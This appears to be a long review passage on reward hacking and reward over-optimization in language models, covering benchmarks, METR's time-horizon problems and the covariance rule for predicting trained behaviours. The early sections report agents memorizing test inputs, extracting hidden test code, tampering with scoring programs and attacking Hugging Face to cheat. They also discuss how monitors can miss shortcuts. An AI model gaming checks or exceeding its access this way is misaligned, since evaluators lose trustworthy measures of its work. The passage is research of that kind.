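Developers can measure the fit to visible tests by keeping other tests hidden. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to an entire operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features separately, and the hidden ones combined them. In a database task, for example, a hidden test might join two tables, group the results and filter the groups. The written specification already required such combinations to work. The researchers define

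reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. An agent that passed 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones would have a gap of 38 percentage points. One agent, asked to build a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run), instead wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

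Larger tasks had larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000 lines. Giving agents more rounds of improvement did not reliably close the gap.

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, but the measure can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from an honest failure. For example, an agent may implement every feature properly but fail to make them work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which could mean that they hacked more or that they were less skilled at building large systems.

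Studies disagree about whether more capable models hack more, and differences between their tests help explain why. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. A more capable model is better at getting around an impossible test, but in *SpecBench* it is also better at writing code that passes the hidden tests.

Other rates reported in 2026 are higher. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a version of SWE-bench. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful runs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside four companies, found attempted hacks in about 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs on an early version of the MirrorCode task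 set.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and classified 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Because each study gave agents different opportunities to hack and counted different acts as hacking, none of these percentages estimates how often agents hack in everyday work.

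### Three time horizons for one model

Even one model's result on one set of tasks can depend on how evaluators score its hacks. METR summarizes a model's ability with a *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

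METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one task, Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

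| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats successfully four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the evaluator discards the four runs with cheating, the rate is three out of six, or 50%.

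METR usually counts cheating as failure. This may underestimate ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left several of the longest and most informative tasks with no data, so the resulting estimate has a wide interval.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

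### How far better tests can help

One could reply that the tests and environments are badly built and that developers should fix them. Thaman provides the most direct support for this. His standard environment followed common practice and left grading scripts and related files where the agent could reach them. The hardened version protected those files, checked each step, varied intermediate results and restricted what the agent could read. Hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

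Restricting access to the tests also reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. Read-only access made cheating less common, especially for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing the tests, but agents could still write code for the specific cases they saw. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, partly because a model can't match an arbitrary wrong value it has never seen. However, hiding them also lowered scores on the original tasks.

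These experiments used models that were already trained, so they show that hardening can block hacks but not that it produces a model less prone to hacking. *The Verification Horizon* offers evidence from training. The Qwen team first scored web pages with an AI judge that looked at screenshots and source code. The policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A judge that also watched the page respond to clicks and typing in a real browser avoided this problem, and the policy reached higher test scores.

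For ordinary coding tasks, the team had removed later fixes from each project's history and cut off network access where the task didn't need it. The policy still retrieved a ready-made solution in about 4% of its runs, and 72% of those runs passed, compared with 60% of all runs. Runs that tampered with the scoring program passed only 41% of the time. Tampering could still have raised the chance of passing, since agents may have tried it mainly on tasks they would otherwise have failed.

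The Qwen team therefore added a monitor that examined each run's commands, files and network use and penalized suspicious actions. A reviewing agent regularly looked for new shortcuts to add to the list of known ones. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Outcome | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged action | 40.2% | 60.5% |
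| Passed with a flagged action | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor passed the tests more often, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen it. The monitored model had far more passes with no flagged action. But the same monitor set the penalties and counted the hacks, so any shortcut it missed would count as clean. An independent review of the final runs would give stronger evidence.

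Penalizing an agent for reasoning that a monitor has flagged can make misbehaviour less visible without removing it. METR suggests using the monitor to find an exploit and then fixing the scoring program. This removes the reward for that hack without rewarding the agent for evading the monitor.

Developers can only fix the exploits they find or anticipate, and agents may look for others. Rogero reports that when the Qwen team blocked certain GitHub commands in earlier work, agents tried to get the same information with other commands. He also reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective over time unless evaluators keep improving it as models find subtler exploits.

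## Predicting which behaviours a change of reward will raise

Developers usually find out which behaviours a reward encourages only after training a model on it. OpenAI noticed the goblins in a released product, and Meta noticed the farewells in tests with real users. Developers might be able to predict such behaviours sooner with a simple rule. Early in training, a feature grows in proportion to its covariance with the reward among responses to the same prompt.

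*Covariance* measures how two quantities vary together. For each response, we multiply the two quantities' differences from their averages, then average these products over all responses. The covariance of headers with reward is positive if responses with more headers than average tend to earn more reward than average.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose training proceeds in small steps. Each step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η × reward), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1. This is the formula for the ideal policy with η in place of 1/λ.

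When η is small, exp(η × reward) is close to 1 + η × reward. If f is the amount of some feature in a response and r is the reward, the new average of f is therefore about

(mean(f) + η × mean(f × r)) / (1 + η × mean(r))

Subtracting the old average and dropping terms in η² gives

change in mean(f) ≈ η × (mean(f × r) − mean(f) × mean(r)) = η × Cov(f, r)

The rule uses the covariance within each prompt because this idealized training only shifts probability between responses to the same prompt. If answers to coding questions contain more lists and earn more reward than poems do, training won't add lists to poems for that reason alone.

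George Price published the general form of this equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. His version is exact, and it uses w, an individual's number of offspring relative to the average, in place of the reward. It also has a second term, called transmission. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that this term covers everything other than changes in frequency, such as differences in a trait between parents and their offspring.

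*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies Price's equation to language models, with w defined as a response's new probability divided by its old one. The transmission term is zero for any feature of the text, such as the number of headers, because a given response has the same features whichever version of the model wrote it.

The condition for growing sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues derived is the same rule, applied to whether an answer agrees with the user.

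### An example with four responses

Suppose a model gives one of four responses to a prompt, each 25% of the time, and the reward model gives a reward of 1 to any response with headers and 0 to the others.

| Response | Headers | Closing summary | Joke | Reward | Probability after a step with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 26.25% |
| B | Yes | No | No | 1 | 26.25% |
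| C | No | No | No | 0 | 23.75% |
| D | No | No | No | 0 | 23.75% |

The covariance between headers and reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the rule predicts a rise of 2.5 percentage points, from 50% to 52.5%. For closing summaries, the covariance is 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so it predicts a rise from 25% to 26.25%. Both predictions match the table.

Deleting the summary from response A does not change the reward, but summaries still become more common because the only response with a summary also has headers, which raise the reward. No response contains a joke, so jokes have zero covariance with the reward, and their share stays at zero however highly the reward model would have scored them.

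A forecast made from the starting policy eventually becomes inaccurate, because the covariance changes as the policy changes. If the steps add up to η = 3, the rule predicts that 125% of responses will have headers, while the true figure is 95%. Summaries level off near 50%, because once nearly every response has headers, having a summary is no longer correlated with a higher reward.

### Features that rise without a price

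Soubki and colleagues call this effect *trait hitchhiking* and compare it to animal breeding. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggestion of one of the four options, and the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. When tested with wrong suggestions, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every one. Wrong suggestions hardly influenced the models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time.

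The reward was not defined in terms of the suggestions, but agreeing with them made a correct answer more likely whenever they were more reliable than guessing. Choosing the suggested option could therefore help the model earn the reward, which makes this case slightly different from the closing summary in the example.

Soubki and colleagues also found that Price's equation reproduced the measured change in the influence of suggestions to within about 0.03 on average. This was not a forecast, because they calculated w from the model after each update. Since the equation is also an identity, the close match mainly shows that they sampled enough responses. They describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened.

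### Behaviours that training never sees

A training run may also sample a rare behaviour too seldom to reinforce it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In these puzzles, a familiar tool such as a key usually opens a lock, but once it has failed twice, the other tool is more likely to work.

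The researchers controlled how often the pretraining games showed this switch. When it appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, nine of ten reinforcement-learning runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs did, and switching became rarer. Under the idealized formula, switching would have become more common, because it earned more reward on average.

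The algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same puzzle, so it can reinforce switching only if at least one attempt in the group switches and wins. The expected number of such groups, calculated before training, predicted which runs would succeed. Runs with about 35 expected groups had an even chance of success, and those with about 80 had a 90% chance, although changes to the training settings moved these thresholds. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned with the original amount.

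If the model switches and wins in one attempt in a thousand, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 0.8% of the time. A run would need about 4,400 groups to reach 35 successes. A developer can use the same calculation for an unwanted behaviour, such as a rare way of fooling the tests, if the starting model produces it often enough to estimate its frequency.

Real networks can also learn a behaviour on prompts where they have never tried it. In one run, the model never used the second tool on one of the nine kinds of obstacle, yet its probability of switching to that tool on that kind rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general habit of switching tools from its experience with the other eight.

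### A test with planted prices

A rule that explains known cases may fit them only in hindsight. To test it on new ones, Wang, Zhang and colleagues changed what a reward model rewards and predicted the effect before training. If a developer replaces one reward model with another, the rule becomes

change in mean(f) ≈ κ × Cov(f, new reward − old reward)

where κ is a constant that depends on how long and how fast the policy trains. The forecast needs only a sample of responses from the current policy and the scores that both reward models give them.

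The researchers compared it with a forecast based only on how much the reward for each listed feature had changed. That method measures each change by deleting the feature from many responses, then adds up the effects, allowing for features that tend to occur together.

They used the Qwen policy with 1.7 billion parameters and the Qwen reward model from the study of two equally accurate reward models. They changed the reward for four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of outside resources. They did this by retraining the reward model on its original comparisons plus about 600 pairs for each feature, in which the two responses differed only in that feature. Another 600 pairs, in which one response was missing a randomly chosen sentence, helped keep the reward for ordinary content steady.

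Each pair was labelled with the probability that one response would be preferred over the other. For a *placebo* model, the researchers used the probability implied by the original reward model's scores, so retraining should not have changed how much the model rewarded any feature. For a treated model, they shifted the gap between the two scores before converting it to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, if the original model scored the two responses equally, the placebo label was 50%. Raising the gap by 4 changed the label to 98%, which trained the treated model to score the version with headers much higher.

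Eight treated reward models combined higher and lower rewards for the four features. The researchers trained six parent policies against each of these models and the placebo for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs. Before the first run, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every parent policy, calculated all the forecasts and fixed their analysis plan.

### What the forecasts got right

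Two of the treated reward models led their policies to write extremely long responses. Both models had raised the reward for closing summaries and lowered it for headers. By step 200, 48% and 30% of their policies' responses had reached the length limit, compared with 2% to 3% for the placebo. The researchers left these two models out of the main results under a rule fixed in advance.

The other six models and four features gave 24 changes to predict. For 20 of them, the covariance forecast had the same direction for all six parent policies, and all 20 were right. The price forecast also got those 20 directions right, so direction alone didn't distinguish the two methods.

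To assess how well each method predicted the size of the changes, the researchers calculated the share of the changes it explained at the end of training. They did this for headers and bold text, for list markers and for length. A score of 100% means a perfect forecast, and 0% means a forecast no better than predicting no change.

| Feature | Explained by covariance | Explained by prices |
|---|---|---|
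| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three together | 82% | 50% |

These percentages slightly overstate how well both methods predict, because the researchers fitted κ to the results, separately for each feature. Using one value for all three features left the covariance figure at 82% and lowered the price figure to 45%. Including the two excluded models would have widened the gap, to 83% for covariance and 15% for price, so leaving them out did not favour the covariance forecast.

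Length accounts for most of the difference. Deleting length from a response without changing anything else is impossible, so the forecast based on deleting features can predict longer responses only if length is correlated with a feature on its list. When the researchers increased the reward for headers, the retrained reward model also gave higher scores to the longer responses that tend to have headers. Deleting the headers leaves the extra text in place, so the deletion-based forecast does not include this effect. The covariance forecast includes it because it uses each response's whole change in score.

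The reward-based forecast predicted shorter responses for two treated models that lowered the reward for headers, but their responses grew longer by more than one standard deviation.

A feature's effect on reward also depends on what else the response contains. With the original reward model, deleting headers and bold text lowered the reward by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. Scoring whole responses captures this interaction, which a list of separate effects would miss.

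The covariance forecast was worse for lists of outside resources, which appeared in only 3% of responses and changed far less than a single κ for all features would imply. When the researchers left out length and used one κ for the four deletable features, prices explained 69% of the changes and covariance only 38%. They had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that the covariance rule may overstate how quickly rare features will respond.

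The fitted values of κ for the three main features were between 41 and 49, far below the ideal optimum's value of 1/λ = 200. The formula for the ideal policy predicted the direction of the change but would have overestimated how far the policy moved in 200 training steps.

### Replacing the reward model with a better one

Developers are more likely to replace a reward model with a better one than to deliberately change how much it rewards particular behaviours, so the researchers switched three of the parent policies to reward models trained on more data. Two were Qwen models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and the third was a Llama model trained on 20,000. This time the researchers kept the values of κ from the earlier runs, so they also forecast the sizes of the changes in behaviour.

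The covariance forecast got all seven stable directions right and explained 66% of the changes. Its accuracy varied by feature and model. Under the Llama reward model, for example, the policy added about three and a half times as many headers as predicted.

Formatting and length increased under all three replacement reward models, even though these were more accurate. Rent (the part of the proxy reward that the gold reward does not support) fell and the gold reward rose, as was also forecast. More formatting is therefore not a reliable sign that a new reward model is worse.

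### How long a forecast lasts

A developer cares more about whether an edit improves quality than about the number of headers. The same rule can forecast whether quality will improve if the developer uses rent or the gold reward as the feature. This requires a better judge to score the sampled responses, but the developer does not need to guess which habits the policy will pick up.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared the predicted and actual rankings of the six planted edits by change in rent. The rank correlation was 0.94 over steps 20 to 30 but fell to −0.77 by steps 160 to 200, so the order had largely reversed.

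The forecast's top-ranked edit lowered the reward for headers and raised the reward for list markers, among other changes. It produced the largest early fall in rent, 0.03 standard deviations, but by the end it had produced the largest rise, 0.23. A short trial run would have been as misleading as the forecast, because the measured ranking of edits after 30 steps had also reversed by step 200.

The forecasts of headers, lists and length still worked well at that point. But most of the late rise in rent came from changes in the responses that none of the measured features captured, so predicting those features was not enough to predict quality.

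The order of the three real replacements did not reverse, and the covariance forecast ranked them correctly both early and late. It also predicted the direction of change correctly for every policy. Ranking three items correctly is weak evidence, since a random guess would do so one time in six, but the correct directions add some support.

The policies that ended with more rent had generally moved further from their starting points, and they moved furthest after a cut in the price of headers. None of the real replacements included such a cut, which may explain why their order did not reverse. In a follow-up experiment with equal price cuts and rises, the policy again moved further after the cut, but the gold reward did not consistently fall as the distance increased. The cause of the reversal is still uncertain.

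The follow-up showed that the incentives can change during training. With λ at 0.02, the incentive to remove formatting after a cut in its reward had doubled by step 400. With λ at 0.005, it had changed sign, so the reward model meant to discourage formatting now encouraged it. The researchers recommend resampling the policy during training and recalculating the covariance.

The Llama policy that learned to deflect questions in the study by Wang, Du and colleagues may be another case of an outdated forecast. The rule would have predicted slightly more invention from the scores of the policy's starting responses, but invention fell.

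All the forecasts of planted edits and replacements are for one 1.7-billion-parameter policy, trained mostly with one algorithm. A second algorithm, which divides rewards by their spread within each group, gave similar results, including the late reversal. But larger models may change faster or produce behaviours that a small model never does.

A sample of 16 responses per prompt will miss most behaviours that occur once in 10,000 responses. *PoEM* (2026) offers another way to preview a reward, by combining policies that developers have already trained on other rewards, but it does not test whether such a preview would reveal rare failures.

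### Flattery and goblins

The rule fits the available evidence on flattery, including the steady rate of agreement under the two equally accurate reward models. Shapira and colleagues tested it more directly. For each question containing a user's wrong belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they used best-of-n with a standard chatbot, increasing n raised agreement on these questions and lowered it on the others, as expected from the differences in average score.

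These results do not show whether the rule would have predicted the flattery in the GPT-4o update. Testing this would require scores for flattering and candid answers to the same prompts, under both the old and the new combination of rewards, and OpenAI has not published them.

In the goblin case, OpenAI found that answers with creature words scored higher, which is consistent with those words becoming more common. Predicting the size of the increase would also require knowing the average gap in reward and how often the words appeared before training. Even that prediction would cover only prompts with the Nerdy instruction, not the spread to other conversations.

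## Why true quality levels off or falls, and what limits the damage

When a model is trained against a flawed score, the true quality of its answers can level off instead of falling. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality rose and then fell. In the study of two equally accurate reward models by Wang, Du and colleagues, it rose and then mostly stayed flat. The difference matters to developers because extra training damages the model if quality has peaked and is falling, but only wastes computing power if quality has leveled off.

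### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law covers several different problems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort them into four kinds.

| Kind | Why the proxy stops tracking the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains noise, so choosing high scores also selects for noise | A basketball team drafts players by height alone |
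| Extremal | Optimization reaches situations where the usual relationship no longer holds | Average speed goes with short commutes until a car stops on the ramp |
| Causal | Raising the proxy directly does nothing for the goal | Informative answers tend to be longer, but padding adds no information |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the proxy | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

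The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, and the example about padding from Gao and colleagues.

Extremal failures can happen in two ways. A model fitted to a narrow range of cases may be too simple to hold outside it, or the relationship itself may change. For instance, a wind gauge pushed past its design limits may read too low, which changes how its readings relate to storm damage. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. Pan and colleagues saw such changes in their traffic simulator.

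These kinds of over-optimization often occur together, and researchers draw the boundaries between them differently. Manheim and Garrabrant would count a coding agent that edits its tests as a version of the cobra story, since the developer created the incentive and the agent responded in a way the developer didn't foresee. Gao and colleagues use "adversarial" only for a policy that actively manipulates its reward model.

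### Why ordinary noise does not cause a fall

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose a response's proxy reward U is its true quality V plus an error E, where V and E are independent and each has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero. We want to find the average true quality of responses with a given proxy reward.

Take a number b and consider V − b × U, the part of true quality that b × U fails to predict. Its covariance with the proxy reward is

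Cov(V − b × U, U) = Var(V) − b × (Var(V) + Var(E))

This is zero when b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). When two jointly normal quantities have zero covariance they are independent, so V − b × U then averages zero whatever the proxy reward. It follows that

mean true quality = proxy reward × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

If the variance of true quality is 1 and the variance of the error is 0.5, true quality rises 1 / 1.5, or two thirds, as much as proxy reward. A gain of 3 in proxy reward then brings a gain of 2 in true quality.

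With noise of this kind, each further unit of proxy reward adds two thirds of a unit of true quality, however far optimization goes. True quality therefore rises more slowly than proxy reward but never levels off or falls. The capture index (the share of the proxy gain that is rent) would also stay constant during training. In the study of two equally accurate reward models, the index rose, so something else must have contributed.

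Manheim and Garrabrant point out that any inexact proxy has this problem. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to beat, because a developer can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. But discounting every score by the same fraction leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so best-of-n would still choose the same response. The discount changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others and the developer knows which.

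### Rare responses with enormous rewards

Errors can do more harm if extreme values are not very rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as that value grows. Wealth and financial returns roughly fit this definition. Normal distributions are *light-tailed*.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. If the starting policy's proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean and its true quality is light-tailed, some policies can achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, yet have no better true quality. This holds even if the error is not independent of quality.

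In an invented example, the chance that a response earns a reward above t is 1/t³ with a heavy tail and exp(−t) with a light tail. In both cases, training raises the frequency of these responses to 10/t and otherwise leaves the policy's relative frequencies unchanged.

| Reward threshold (t) | New frequency above t | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
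| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

In every row, the mean reward rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and by 10 with the light one. The KL divergence is roughly the rare responses' new frequency times the logarithm of how many times more likely they have become. With the heavy tail, that logarithm grows slowly as t increases, while the new frequency falls in proportion to 1/t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero. With the light tail, the logarithm grows about as fast as t, so the divergence stays near 10 nats.

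Raising λ does not solve the problem, because for any λ some policy earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty. The formula for the ideal policy also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the average of exp(reward / λ) is infinite and no rescaling can make the probabilities add up to 1.

Such a policy would be hard to recognize from samples of its answers. The one in the last row of the table behaves exactly like the starting policy 99.9% of the time. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post about the same result, drew the objection that developers could easily spot the enormous rewards during training, and its wording was changed from "impossible" to "difficult" in response.

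Like the theorem about hackable rewards, this result shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case true quality might grow too.

They also prove that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the ideal policy grows without limit as λ shrinks.

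Heavy tails also matter when a system simply keeps the responses that score above a cutoff. Suppose the error in the score is independent of quality but has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the cutoff rises, the average quality of the kept responses eventually returns to its level before selection, because a huge error got nearly all of them past the cutoff. A better response always needs a smaller error to pass, so average quality can fall below that level only if the errors depend on quality.

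El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless, from a *strong* one, where it does harm. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which one applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines similar categories without assuming that the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

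Developers can rule out infinite rewards by keeping the reward within fixed limits, or by capping how much training may multiply the odds of any response. But limits on the reward can hide real differences between large values. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, developers clip the profits used to reward a trading agent, so it has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond those limits. Limits also don't prevent other kinds of reward hacking. For example, coding agents learn to cheat on software tests even though the reward for passing is at most 1.

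### Errors in real reward models

To test whether heavy tails occur in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 short responses from a Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

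Random samples reveal little about extreme values, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the chat model's own responses. But the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it, so a policy that used it in 1% of responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so more extreme ones may exist.

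These measurements don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, since it should keep rising if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, and that responses with large errors also tend to be bad. They also acknowledge that the errors of OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than those of the open models they tested.

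True quality can fall simply because the reward model's error depends on the answer's quality. In the earlier three-answer example, no reward exceeded 2, but quality collapsed because the worst answer had the largest error.

Even a reward model that is right on average at every level of quality can cause a fall. Kwa and colleagues describe one. True quality is normal with a variance of 1. The reward model scores responses perfectly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, but adds normal errors with a mean of zero and a variance of 4 to the mediocre responses in between. Keeping responses that score above 1 gives an average quality of 0.74. Keeping only those that score above 3 gives 0.34, because most of these are mediocre responses with a lucky error. (The paper says the average goes to 0 as the cutoff rises, but with normal errors it eventually climbs back towards 1. Either way, it no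 longer grows without limit.)

### Falls without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can lead to over-optimization even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality rose and then fell.

One study trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of λ, which sets the strength of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As λ shrank and the models moved further from their starting points, their win rates rose and then fell. Models with a weak KL constraint often did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse before they had seen every example once.

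Larger models were less prone to over-optimization. The smallest showed signs of it almost immediately, while the largest showed little or none when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger policies, but they kept the reward model fixed while varying the policy's size. In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger implicit reward model.

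The formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic function of KL divergence. But a quadratic function of d, the square root of KL divergence, worked about equally well, so these results give no reason to prefer either of the two original formulas. Correcting for length changed the results at different levels of KL divergence but didn't remove the fall.

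Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality to what the training data leave undetermined. DPO's loss depends on how much training has changed the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, but it doesn't specify how likely other responses should be.

Suppose a model can answer A, B or C, and it starts with A and B equally likely. The data contain one judgement for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely, whether each has a probability of 50% or each has 1% and C has 98%, even though nobody judged C. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

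This differs from exploiting a reward model's mistakes. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's new responses, even if it scores some of them inaccurately. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gets no feedback on new responses.

### A plateau in the October 2026 study

Wang, Du and colleagues measured how much gold reward their policies lost between the peak and the end of training. They first smoothed the reward curve, because the highest of many noisy measurements usually overstates the true peak. In simulations with no real loss, smoothing reduced the apparent loss from 0.09 to 0.02 standard deviations.

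With λ at 0.005, the losses ranged from 0.00 to 0.10 standard deviations. Single runs with λ at 0.01 and 0.05 lost at most 0.007, and an exploratory run with λ at 0.001 lost 0.067.

The researchers attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which limits how far a policy can move. Their evidence is thin, because the loss at 0.001 comes from one run and is within the range of losses at 0.005. The explanation does fit Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping, since stopping the policy near its peak would leave quality roughly flat.

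However, the policies had moved far from their starting points in absolute terms. The Llama policies ended at KL divergences of 179 and 261 nats. The over-optimized summarizer that Stiennon and colleagues described had moved about 250 nats, and its summaries were barely readable. The newer policies wrote much longer responses, so the same total may represent a smaller change per token. KL divergence alone is evidently a poor guide to whether a policy has passed its peak.

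### What the comparisons can support

Quality may also level off because the reward model has run out of information. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit on how much any policy can gain from a given number of comparisons:

greatest gain = σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a particular prompt. The derivation assumes that true quality is normally distributed and independent across responses.

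Shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ upwards by g produces a KL divergence of g² / (2σ²) nats from the original, and no other change raises the average by g with a smaller divergence. A policy limited to K nats can therefore raise the average by at most σ × √(2K).

The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, by assumption, provide no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of these are relevant to a new prompt. The best of N normally distributed values exceeds their mean by at most about σ × √(2 log N) on average, which gives the second part of the formula.

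For example, suppose a fraction p = 0.01 of responses are relevant to a prompt and the developer has M = 100,000 comparisons. Then log(1 + 2pM) is about 7.6, and the greatest gain is 3.9 standard deviations. Allowing more than 7.6 nats of KL divergence does not raise this limit. With a million comparisons, the limit is 4.5 standard deviations, so ten times as much data raises it by only 14%.

The limit flattens but does not fall as KL divergence increases, because it describes the best possible use of the comparisons. A real reward model with systematic errors can lead the policy to something worse.

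To test the prediction about data, the researchers had their gold model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies of three sizes on them. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They repeated the test with the samples reweighted by the formula for the ideal policy.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results strongly support diminishing returns but barely distinguish √log M from log M. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better than log M. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

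Gao and colleagues had found no such regular pattern when they varied the amount of data. But the newer study only selected or reweighted responses from the starting policy and did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. It also used no human judgements, and the true rewards for its four sample prompts were skewed rather than normally distributed.

The best-of-n results from Wang, Du and colleagues also show diminishing returns. Raising the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 20,000 lowered the average capture index by 0.17, and raising it to 80,000 lowered the index by a further 0.08.

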